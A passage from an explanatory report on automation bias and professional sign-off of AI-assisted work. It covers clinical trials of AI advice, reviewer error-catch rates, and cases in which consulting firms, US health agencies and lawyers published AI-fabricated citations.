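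The largest trial to look for copying in real consultations found no sign of it. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes a report with a suggested diagnosis and tests. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. If the specialists had been copying the chatbot, their notes on PreA patients should have looked different from their notes on other patients. A program trained to tell the two apart did little better than chance. The researchers also found no significant differences in the recorded histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

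The design partly explains this result. The specialists read each report on the patient's own phone, which the researchers chose to prevent copying. They spent about 15 seconds on each report, and the relevant part of their own notes was often blank. The test would detect a general shift in the notes but could miss a few wrong diagnoses that doctors had accepted. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial did not measure how often doctors catch them. Still, the specialists had a fluent machine-written assessment for each of these patients, and 65 percent of them called the tool useful, yet their notes did not come to resemble its output, possibly because the phone made copying slightly harder.

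### When right advice outweighs wrong advice

Experiments that plant errors are designed to reveal harm. In normal use most advice is right, and its benefit can be larger than the harm. In the Spanish simulation, the doctors' list of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6 percent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it, after statistical adjustment. Across all the consultations, when doctors could see the advice, they agreed with correct suggestions about 13 points more often and with wrong ones about 5 points more often. The paper's listed affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant. The doctors without the assistant also had no reference works, so the benefit in ordinary practice is probably smaller.

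*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI support raised the probability of a right decision "by a factor of ten". That must refer to the odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts below 10 percent. Wrong support made the professionals less accurate than they were alone.

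The strongest evidence of benefit comes from breast screening in Sweden. Sánchez summarises the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the other, and AI support reduced the radiologists' reading by 44 percent. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, so the AI does not seem to have led the radiologists to miss dangerous tumours. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

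Whether advice helps overall depends on how often it is right. If *p* is the share of advice that is right, *g* the gain in accuracy from right advice and *h* the loss from wrong advice, the advice helps on average when

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,h$$

If right advice adds 10 points and wrong advice subtracts 40, the model must be right more than 80 percent of the time to be worth consulting. Many models now score well above that on routine tasks. But this is an average over all cases, and a hospital can detect more cancers overall even while its radiologists approve most of the AI's mistakes. The value of a professional's signature to a reader depends on how many of those mistakes the professional catches, because the model was already right about the rest.

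### What changes the catch rate

AI has helped with scans more than with open-ended diagnosis, and Sánchez suggests this is because its output on scans is easier to check. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a scan in seconds, but a doctor checking a proposed diagnosis has to do much of the reasoning that the model was supposed to save. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits a finding reported in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify.

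When professionals review documents, the time needed for checking can limit how many errors they catch, even without any bias toward accepting the machine's output. Suppose a brief cites 40 cases, and it takes ten minutes to read enough of each one to check that it supports the claim. A lawyer would need almost seven hours to check them all. With one hour available, the lawyer can check six, and will find about 15 percent of the misreported sources unless they can guess which ones look doubtful. Searching for nonexistent cases takes far less time, so the same lawyer could catch close to 100 percent of the fabricated citations. People don't always do even quick checks, though, as the Greek teachers' grades show.

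People also check less when they have less time, as with the mortgage officer who spent about a minute on each affidavit. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) cites reviews that found that automation bias is more common when people decide under time pressure. This is a concern for professional review because employers often adopt AI to save the time that careful checking would take.

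Many firms and regulators expect personal responsibility to make reviewers more careful. Thomas Dratsch told Medical Xpress (2023) that making users feel accountable for their own decisions could reduce automation bias. Two older flight simulator experiments partly support this idea. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students who were told they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than the other students. But in *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), accountability instructions made no significant difference among professional pilots. Pilots who already felt personally accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

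Like those pilots, professionals who sign documents already know that they are responsible, so another reminder on a form may add little. The students' result suggests that what people are accountable for also matters. A lawyer who expects questions about particular citations has more reason to check them than one who is responsible for the brief in general.

In experiments, showing people an AI's reasons has often made them accept more of its advice, right or wrong, instead of helping them spot bad reasons. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, reviews three such studies. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Chen and colleagues found that the effect depended on the type of explanation. Displays of how much each factor had counted gave people nothing to check and did not help, while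 comparable examples improved their decisions. Kim and colleagues found that explanations from language models increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People got better at telling the two apart when they could open a source or notice that the explanation contradicted itself.

General warnings often fail too. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable. A warning of this kind lowers trust in all of the output without helping a reviewer decide which output to distrust.

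### Deciding before seeing the answer

A reviewer who forms an opinion before seeing the model's answer has something to compare it with. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people online, who had to replace the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a meal. An AI suggested replacements and was sometimes wrong. One design asked people to choose before seeing the suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. People relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than with ones that showed the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard.

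The participants in the meal study were not nutritionists, and their choices had no real consequences. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) later studied 19 veterinary radiologists looking for abnormalities in animal X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first did not make the task take longer.

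Deciding first therefore seems to make experts less willing to move in either direction. If a model is right 95 percent of the time, reducing agreement equally across all cases will lose many more right answers than it saves. Deciding first is more useful if experts who disagree with the model recheck the evidence before reaching a verdict. The method also has to change for long drafts, because nobody can write a 40-page report in advance to compare with the model's version. A consultant could write down the market size they expect before reading the draft's estimate, and a doctor could write down the main findings before opening the software's note. That part of the review would then be an independent check, as long as the expert had not already seen the model's answer elsewhere.

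### Rare errors and better models

People are worse at finding things that rarely occur. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's screening service, where cancer is rare, over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half of them had cancer, they missed 12 percent. Rarity is the more likely explanation for the difference, since it has the same effect in many laboratory search tasks, though the radiologists may have concentrated harder in a test session.

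Reviewers could likewise become less careful when a model rarely makes mistakes. A reviewer who finds an error in every third draft has a reason to keep looking, but after 200 drafts without an error, the next check will seem like a waste of time.

Even an attentive reviewer will find it harder to act on a suspicion when the model is good. Suppose a reviewer answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90 percent of the time, and the model makes its mistakes independently of the reviewer. If the model is right 80 percent of the time, the two disagree in 26 percent of cases. The reviewer is right in 18 out of every 26 disagreements, so it makes sense for them to trust their own judgement. If the model is right 99 percent of the time, the two disagree in 10.8 percent of cases, and the reviewer is right in only one out of every 12 disagreements. A sensible reviewer will then defer to the model and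 approve even the errors they noticed.

The reviewer needs outside evidence, such as the original source, to do better. If the reviewer looks up every disagreement with the weaker model, about two in three look-ups find an error. With the stronger model, finding one error takes 12 look-ups, which few employers will pay for.

The remaining errors also tend to be different, because developers first remove the ones that are easiest to detect, including many that a reviewer could have caught. For example, a reviewer who has learned to look for dead links may find nothing wrong with drafts from a model that searches the web.

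A more accurate model can reduce the number of errors that reach the reader even when the reviewer catches a smaller share of them, but it doesn't always. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and the reviewer catches 80 percent, so 20 get through. If a better model makes 50 errors but the reviewer catches only 50 percent, 25 get through. If the model makes 20 errors and the reviewer catches 20 percent, 16 get through. In that last case the reviewer catches only four errors, so nearly all of the document's reliability comes from the model.

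### From the experiments to real sign-off

None of the experiments measured what happens when professionals sign a document that others will rely on, and their conditions differ from those of real work in ways that could raise or lower the share of errors caught. The planted errors were far more common than errors are in most real work. The advice was wrong in 12 of 40 test cases in the mammogram experiment, and in half of the cases for the misled doctors in Pakistan. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used one mammogram with cancer for every healthy one, whereas Swedish screening finds about five cancers in 1,000 women. If people are less vigilant when errors are rare, professionals could catch a smaller share of them in real work than in the experiments.

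However, nobody in these experiments could harm a patient or lose a licence. Real professionals can consult colleagues, order another test or leave a difficult case until the next day. They may also learn a tool's weaknesses over months of use, although some weaknesses don't show up in one person's cases. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals installed before any independent evaluation. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Clinicians had seen its alerts one patient at a time and could not judge its overall performance.

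Long use of AI may also weaken the skills that a reviewer needs. At four Polish endoscopy centres, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies during the three months before the centres introduced AI. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without it. Sánchez treats this as an early signal, because the patients or the season might explain the change. If AI use did cause the decline, experiments with people who are new to a tool will overstate how often people who have used it for years catch its errors.

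Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that tests of clinical AI focus too much on whether doctors trust the system, follow it or do well at the system's own task, and often fail to show when it is useful to them. The experiments with language models are also dated, because they used GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o, and newer models make fewer errors and different ones. The way people respond to advice has probably changed less.

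Reviewing a document before signing it is also a different task from those in the experiments. Each experimental case had one question and one answer, while a consultant's report may contain hundreds of claims, most of which the partner who signs it has no particular reason to question. Whether the partner catches a false reference depends mainly on whether anyone opens the source, which the experiments did not test. It would therefore be a mistake to use the mammogram study's 20 or 46 percent in the formula for a legal brief or an audit. The experiments do give good reason to doubt that having a qualified reviewer is enough to catch most errors. The policy scholar Ben Green has criticised rules on human oversight for assuming that it is.

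An organisation could measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some itself. Airport security services add images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real luggage to keep screeners alert and see how many they find. A law firm or consultancy could plant a few false references and misreported sources in its drafts, count how many the reviewers find, and remove the rest before anyone signs.

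## How did AI fabrications get into reports by consultants and governments?

The best-documented case involves Deloitte, one of the four big accounting and consulting groups, and its review of an Australian welfare system. The Australian government later released much of its correspondence with the firm under freedom-of-information law, including Deloitte's account of how false references got into the review.

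### Deloitte's welfare review

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to examine the Targeted Compliance Framework, the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte had to check whether the system's code followed the law and the department's policy. The contract was worth A$440,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. The final report is dated 4 July 2025.

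The department had agreed to one use of AI, a ChatGPT-based tool that ran in the department's cloud account and helped to analyse the code. In a letter to the finance department, Deloitte (2025) disclosed two more uses, both of which came after the review itself was finished. The team had asked chatbots to shorten a summary of a court case, and to complete and format the report's citations. For the citations, the team gave the chatbot a list of sources and the draft references, and told it to follow a style guide.

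A model asked to complete a reference may fill gaps with likely details. That probably explains why Deloitte cited, on five pages, a nonexistent 2021 book attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*. Crawford had written blog posts with similar titles, and the reference included a publisher and page numbers.

Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors, and the Australian Financial Review reported them in August, according to Fortune (2025). The journalist's list of errors is in *Urgent response requested* (Rishniw, 2025), a set of letters and emails between a senior official at the employment department and Deloitte. It includes two nonexistent books, an article that apparently didn't exist either, and a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title. Deloitte had also misreported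 what Carney's article says, citing it in support of a principle of software design when it argues against excessive conditions on welfare payments.

Deloitte told the finance department that staff had reviewed the chatbots' output, as its policies required, and had corrected some errors but not all. Six weeks later, the firm's Australian chief executive admitted in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both statements could be true if staff reviewed the output but did less than the policies required.

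The two sides also disagreed about whether Deloitte had told the employment department what caused the errors. Deloitte wrote that it had. Rishniw replied that Deloitte's staff had apologised for poorly transcribed citations but had never mentioned AI as the cause. The official asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, a little over a fifth of the contract's value, and Deloitte refunded part of its fee.

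In September Deloitte delivered a corrected report. It had changed the references, revised the summary of the court case and removed quotations it had falsely attributed to a judge. It had also added a disclosure about AI, which it told the department covered the approved tool for analysing code. Deloitte's list of changes includes no disclosure of the chatbots that had worked on the citations. A reader of the new version could easily blame the code analysis for errors that arose in the formatting.

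Deloitte maintained that none of this affected its findings or recommendations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations kept the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), on its website and began to act on the urgent recommendations. In February 2026 the department replaced the report again to make further corrections, but its web page does not list them. The corrections may have been trivial, but they came after a "comprehensive independent review" under Deloitte's chief risk officer.

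In its coverage of the affair, Storyboard18 wrongly describes Deanna Amato's case against the Commonwealth as "a fabricated court case". The case was real, with a Federal Court file number from 2019, but Deloitte's summary of it contained errors.

### Deloitte in Canada, KPMG and PwC

In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a 526-page Deloitte report on its shortage of nurses and doctors, for which it had paid nearly $1.6 million. Six months later the *Independent*, a local news outlet, found that the report cited invented papers and named real researchers as their authors. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes one such paper, on which Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, was listed as an author even though she had never worked with three of the six supposed co-authors.

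Deloitte Canada said that AI had not written the report and that staff had used it "selectively" to support a few citations. That confirms some use of AI but doesn't establish that AI invented these papers. The firm stood by its recommendations. It later submitted an amended report, according to AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA.

KPMG's October 2025 report on AI agents combined the results of an annual consumer survey with examples of organisations that used the technology. GPTZero judged only five of the report's 45 citations accurate. Another 28 pointed to real sources but had reworded titles or false details, and the remaining 12 were too vague or flawed to trace, according to the accounting news site Going Concern. More seriously, the bank UBS, Britain's NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the Financial Times that KPMG had misdescribed their use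 of AI (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026 and began an investigation.

Whoever approved the KPMG report could have checked these claims independently by writing to the four organisations, since each knew which AI systems it used. The denials suggest that nobody did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the AI system involved and the extent of its use in the report as unconfirmed. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies* suggests that careless use of AI search was probably to blame, which would fit the many garbled references to real pages.

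In July 2026 GPTZero reported invented sources and unsupported claims in four reports that PwC's Middle East firm had published since 2024. PwC had written them to win consulting work, according to The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026). One report advertised a product called Citizen Pulse and claimed that governments in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia relied on it. The Decoder found no evidence that they did. PwC should have been able to check the claim itself, because it was about PwC's own customers. Another report cited what appears to be a made-up study of air quality in Riyadh, according to Brandsit's *False sources in PwC reports*.

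PwC replied that it took accuracy seriously and was "updating a limited number of supporting citations". EY and KPMG had withdrawn their reports, but PwC's statement did not announce a withdrawal. The evidence of AI use is the kind of errors in the reports and the scores from GPTZero's detector, which gave the Citizen Pulse report 84 percent. The reports with the highest scores also had the most false sources, but this is weak evidence because there were only four reports.

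### US health policy

In May 2025 a US presidential commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children. At least 21 of its 522 footnotes had dead links, and several cited studies that do not exist, according to OrthoAtlanta's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now*, a reprint of a HealthDay story. The Washington Post also found that some links contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds to its references. The marker is much stronger evidence of AI use than a detector's score, but it shows only that someone used the software to find sources, not that the software wrote the text. The White House spoke of formatting problems. The government replaced the false references and said the report's substance had not changed.

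A year later Kennedy's department, Health and Human Services (HHS), had the same trouble with a document that set the rules for who could receive public money. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026), in June 2026 HHS issued new funding notices for programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy and cancelled 53 of the 67 existing grants. The notices required programmes to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how the healthy body works, and cited seven articles on the subject.

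Two counties and two other organisations sued, and Kate Talmor, one of their lawyers, looked up the seven citations and could not find five of them as cited. Two appeared to be completely made up, and three resembled articles in other journals. The real articles did not support HHS's claims either, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). One was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, but HHS had cited it on how adolescents make decisions about sex.

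In August 2026 a federal judge barred HHS from applying the policy until the court reaches a final decision (Cooper, *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). The judge described citations that seem not to exist, or not to support the text, as "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The remark is an inference from how the citations look, and the judge did not find that anyone at HHS had used AI.

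The nonexistent citations were a small part of the judge's reasoning, although Crosscheck presents the ruling as a finding that HHS built its policy on them. The judge objected mainly that HHS had left important terms undefined and had not justified requiring abstinence education everywhere, when Congress had set aside separate money for it. The policy would probably have failed at this stage even if all seven footnotes had been accurate.

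The ruling also helped the grant holders less than OrthoAtlanta's headline suggests, because the cancelled grants stayed cancelled unless HHS chose to restore them. In October, one of the counties accused the government of illegally awarding the programme's funds to a contractor with links to President Trump (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds*).

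In Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs’ Reply in Support of Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay* (2026), HHS's opponents complained that the department mostly disputed whether the judge could hear the case and "hardly" defended the policy on its merits.

Governments elsewhere have had similar embarrassments. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases, including one in which South Africa's draft AI policy came under suspicion.

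### Who found the errors

| Document | Time before the errors became public | Who found them | Evidence of AI use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Australia | 7 weeks | An academic | Admitted, with the tools named | Corrected twice, recommendations kept |
| Deloitte, Canada | 6 months | Journalists | Admitted for some citations | Amended, recommendations kept |
| KPMG | Over 7 months | GPTZero | Inferred | Withdrawn |
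| PwC, four reports | Up to about two years | GPTZero | Inferred | Some citations updated |
| US report on children's health | 1 week | Journalists | Software marker in some links | Corrected, conclusions kept |
| HHS funding notices | Weeks | Opposing lawyers | Inferred by a judge | Policy suspended by a court |

Outsiders found the errors in every case, partly because errors that a firm removes before publication don't make the news. Deloitte says its staff did correct some of the errors in the Australian report. The cases therefore can't show what share of false references the firms catch, only that some of the easiest errors to check can get through whatever review a large firm applies to a paid government report.

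The people who found the errors had unusual reasons to look. Rudge knew the research on welfare law, Talmor was trying to win a lawsuit, and GPTZero sells a tool for finding false citations, though the Financial Times verified its findings on KPMG and PwC. Most reports have no such readers. Even the Newfoundland report, which a province was meant to use to plan its health care, was public for six months before anyone reported the errors. These readers also started with references that anyone could look up, so they would have missed a wrong estimate that cited nothing.

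Crosscheck points out that the HHS fabrications appeared where the law required evidence and little existed. By law, three quarters of the programme's money must go to copying approaches that rigorous studies have proved effective, yet HHS itself had noted a "near absence" of educational standards for body literacy. Someone who asks a model for studies that support a claim may well get invented ones if real ones are scarce. Fabrication can also happen where research is plentiful. There is plenty of real scholarship on Australian welfare law, but Deloitte's chatbot apparently invented books while tidying references.

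GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warns that people and AI systems will repeat errors from the big firms because the firms are widely trusted, The Decoder reports. EY's loyalty figures spread this way, but nobody appears to have traced a false claim from the Deloitte, KPMG or PwC reports into a later document.

The HHS notices influenced at least one later document, a funding application by King County, one of the plaintiffs. The county proposed a different programme because the new terms ruled out the one it had been running, according to Hennepin County. King County had to follow the terms whether or not the studies used to support them existed.

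### Do the conclusions survive?

Deloitte defended both of its reports by saying the corrections did not affect the findings, and the US government said much the same about its report on children's health. A conclusion can be right even when a footnote is false. Whether the defence works depends on what the false reference was supporting.

The claim that the fabrications did not affect the findings is most convincing for the Australian review. Deloitte reported defects in the computer system and poor links between the system's rules and the legislation. It could establish these by examining the code, and an invented book about the rule of law has no bearing on whether the code is faulty. Deloitte says it used the chatbots on the citations only after the review was over. The errors about the court case are harder to dismiss, because part of Deloitte's job was to compare the system with the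 law.

The defence is weaker in Newfoundland, where Deloitte used invented papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness. If an invented paper supplied the figure for what a measure costs or achieves, the calculation is missing an input. The conclusion might still hold if real studies give a similar figure, but someone has to find those studies and redo the calculation. KPMG's case studies have no separate conclusion that could still hold, because the false statements were the content. PwC's claim that its government customers included Denmark would likewise still be false with a new footnote.

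Even when a conclusion still stands without a fabricated source, readers have reason to be less confident in it than they were. Suppose a reader thinks a recommendation is 60 percent likely to be sound, based on the consultants' analysis. The reader then sees a citation to a scholarly book that supports it, and thinks such a book is twice as likely to exist if the recommendation is sound than if it is not. The odds rise from 3:2 to 3:1, or 75 percent. When the book turns out not to exist, the reader should go back to 60 percent. If the firm replies that the book never mattered to its analysis, then the reader was wrong to gain confidence from it, but did so because the firm had presented it as support.

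The reader may have to go lower than 60 percent, because the invented book is also evidence about the reviewers. Looking up a title takes a minute. A reviewer who didn't do that for a book cited on five pages may not have done the slower work of checking whether a real source was misreported or a calculation was right. This inference is weaker if the firm reviews its analysis more carefully than its footnotes, as may have happened in Australia, but a reader can't tell from the published report whether it does.

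Replacing the false reference with a real one fixes less than it seems to, because someone who looks for a source to fit a finished sentence will usually find one and may not look for opposing studies. A researcher who reads the literature first might find that it contradicts the recommendation.

A firm could support the defence by listing each false reference, the claim it was cited for, and the evidence that now supports that claim. Deloitte had much of the material for such a list. On the day it delivered the corrected Australian report, it also sent the department copies with the revisions marked, under the subject line "Not for distribution".

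## What happens when lawyers, expert witnesses and judges sign AI-drafted text?

Courts probably catch a larger share of fabricated sources than most readers do. Few readers of a consultant's report, for example, have a reason to look up its footnotes. In a lawsuit, the opposing side has a reason to check citations because an invented precedent can discredit the argument it supports. The judge's staff may check them too, and past decisions are mostly public and easy to search. Courts often describe the fabrications they find in published decisions.

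### What a lawyer certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party who has no lawyer, to sign every written motion and similar paper in a US federal civil case. The signer certifies, to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief, formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that the paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay, and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. The signer also certifies that its factual claims have evidence behind them, or are likely to after further investigation, and that its denials have a reasonable basis.

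A lawyer who relies on the paper later in the case makes the same certification, even if someone else wrote it. When a signer breaks the rule, their firm normally shares responsibility. The judge may impose only the sanction needed to deter the signer and others in a similar position.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from New York in 2023. One lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the resulting brief without checking it. The brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, the two stood by them and submitted what looked like copies of the decisions. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that ChatGPT had written those too. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, wrote that a fake opinion is not "existing law". He fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had made misleading statements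 after the problem came up.

State courts have their own versions of the rule. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court changed its version to require verification that the legal authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Under the federal rule, a lawyer has to infer that duty from the words "reasonable inquiry".

### Who gets caught

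Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has collected court decisions about AI-invented material, usually false citations, since April 2025. He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that his database had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, up from the 979 that Haber gives for 1 March. He includes a case if the court found or implied that someone relied on such material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though he makes some exceptions where a court discussed alleged AI use without confirming it.

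Most of the cases involve people representing themselves. More than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October and counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 (39 percent) involved lawyers. In a separate British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), 64 percent of entries involve people representing themselves, 18 percent involve lawyers, and the rest are mixed or unclear.

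These shares don't show that lawyers are more careful, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents each group files. The totals also leave out whatever the courts missed. In July 2025, Charlotin suspected that there were many more cases than he had found (MPR News, 2025). He now tells Robert that there aren't that many "all things considered". Both could be true, since even many more cases could be a small share of all lawsuits.

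Some of the errors come from lawyers' own research tools. Only 117 of the 587 American entries for lawyers name the AI tool, and Vaquill estimates that 30 to 40 of those 117 name a product sold to the legal profession. A lawyer may have good reason to trust such a product more than ChatGPT, but still has to look up the cases.

### Lawyers who reviewed the draft

In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), a lawyer asked Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal to review a lower court's ruling and had to explain the false authorities in his request. According to Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back*, the lawyer said he had found the fabrications in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. But the court received the uncorrected draft. If that account is right, the review caught the fabrications but didn't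 stop them from reaching the court. Hopkins, who works on risk in the British public sector, recommends tying each approval to a specific version of the document, so that any substitution is visible.

The other side did not take part in the JMOR appeal, so the judges seem to have spotted the problem themselves. Judges also had to do so in *Russell v. Mells*, another Florida appeal, where the plaintiff had no lawyer. *Self-Represented Plaintiff Files Lawsuit, Court Spots AI-Hallucinated Citations—in Defense Lawyer's Filings* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) reports that they found one apparently invented case and two misquoted ones in the defence lawyer's filing. An opposing party is a strong check only when it takes part and has the skill and money to look up the citations.

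Lawyers can also miss invented cases when they read a draft without checking its citations, because such cases usually look normal in a brief. The lawyer in *Clerk of the Ct. v. Rangel* (2025) was working for free on an appeal, had little experience with appeals, and paid a freelance paralegal to help with the brief. He read and finalised the draft, then filed it with nonexistent authority and made-up quotations still in it.

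In January 2026 the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, complained that the plaintiffs' brief misquoted real decisions and attributed invented legal principles to them. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a correction. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the correction removed the quotation marks but still misstated what the cases had decided. The lawyer also complained that the defendants had gone to the court without first discussing the matter with him. Judge Lori Will answered that there was "nothing to negotiate" about fabricated quotations.

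The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was running its trial of Perplexity Enterprise, the AI search tool he had used. He had given the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check, and did not look at them again before filing. His clients won the dispute, but the judge fined him $2,500. The judge spared the firm because it required experienced lawyers to review AI output and more than 200 employees had taken its AI ethics training.

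The correction made the brief harder to check. A reader can easily expose a false quotation by searching the decision for the exact words. Once the quotation marks are gone, the reader has to understand the decision and judge whether the summary is fair. Vaquill reports that an Oregon court called a similar change a cover-up in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where the lawyers had deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law that those cases had supported.

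Sometimes the sign-off itself is false. In *Arbuckle v Tanner*, AI-generated transcripts of a hearing carried the name, registration number and signature of a real court transcriber who had never worked on them. Hopkins writes that the opposing lawyers ordered an independent transcript, found 39 differences and contacted the transcriber. Even careful reading would not have exposed the signature, because the forger had copied genuine details.

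### Expert witnesses and proposed Rule 707

An expert witness tells the court things that the judge can't easily assess, such as whether a drug caused an injury. Experts usually put their opinions in writing first, often in a declaration under penalty of perjury. The lawyer who files it relies on the expert for its contents.

*Kohls v. Ellison* challenged a Minnesota law against using deepfakes, realistic AI-made imitations of people, to influence elections. The state's attorney general defended the law with a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The declaration cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third, which the lawyers challenging the law noticed. Hancock explained that he had drafted parts of it with GPT-4o and left himself notes to add citations. The model apparently generated citations in response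 to those notes.

In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and refused to accept a corrected one. Hancock stood by his points, and the judge was willing to assume that they were accurate and that the mistake was innocent. But he had sworn to a document that contained invented sources, so she could no longer rely on his word. Deloitte's defence that its conclusions were unaffected did not work here, because an expert's testimony is useful only if the judge can trust the expert on matters she can't check herself. The state still defeated the request to suspend the law, on other grounds. Provinzino suggested that a reasonable inquiry under Rule 11 may now require lawyers to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked the results.

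US rulemakers have meanwhile proposed a rule for program output submitted without an expert witness. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering an expert's opinion must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. If a party instead submits a program's estimate of lost profits through an employee who only ran the program, it may argue that Rule 702 does not apply because no expert is giving an opinion. The other side then has nobody to cross-examine about the method. Proposed Rule 707 would make the judge apply Rule 702's tests to such output, but it exempts the output of simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers.

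The proposal is not in force. The judiciary's rules committee published it in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, and the Supreme Court would still have to approve any version, and Congress could block it. It could not take effect before December 2027. One objection is that judges can already apply Rule 702 to machine output. Another is that a special route for machine evidence might encourage parties to do without experts.

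The proposed Rule 707 would not apply to AI output that an expert adopts, because it covers only evidence offered "without an expert witness". It would not have covered Hancock's declaration. The judge would assess the expert's opinion under Rule 702, which can work well if the expert admits that a model did the analysis. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York trust dispute, an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his damages calculation but could not recall what he had typed or explain how the tool worked. The judge put a similar question to Copilot on three court computers and got three slightly different answers. But if an expert presents a model's estimate as their own judgement, the judge and the opposing side may not know to ask about the model. The proposed rule would therefore increase scrutiny of evidence openly presented as machine-made, but change little for evidence presented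 under an expert's name.

### Prosecutors

Prosecutors decide whether a case goes ahead as well as arguing it in court, and many of their documents never reach a judge. In October 2026 the High Court in England heard a challenge to the Crown Prosecution Service's (CPS) decision to continue prosecuting a child. The written record of that decision cited a 2024 case, *R v J*, three times, but no such case exists. The prosecutor said the citation was a mistake for *R v JTB*, a real decision from 2009. The child's lawyers replied that *R v JTB* did not contain the principles in the record either.

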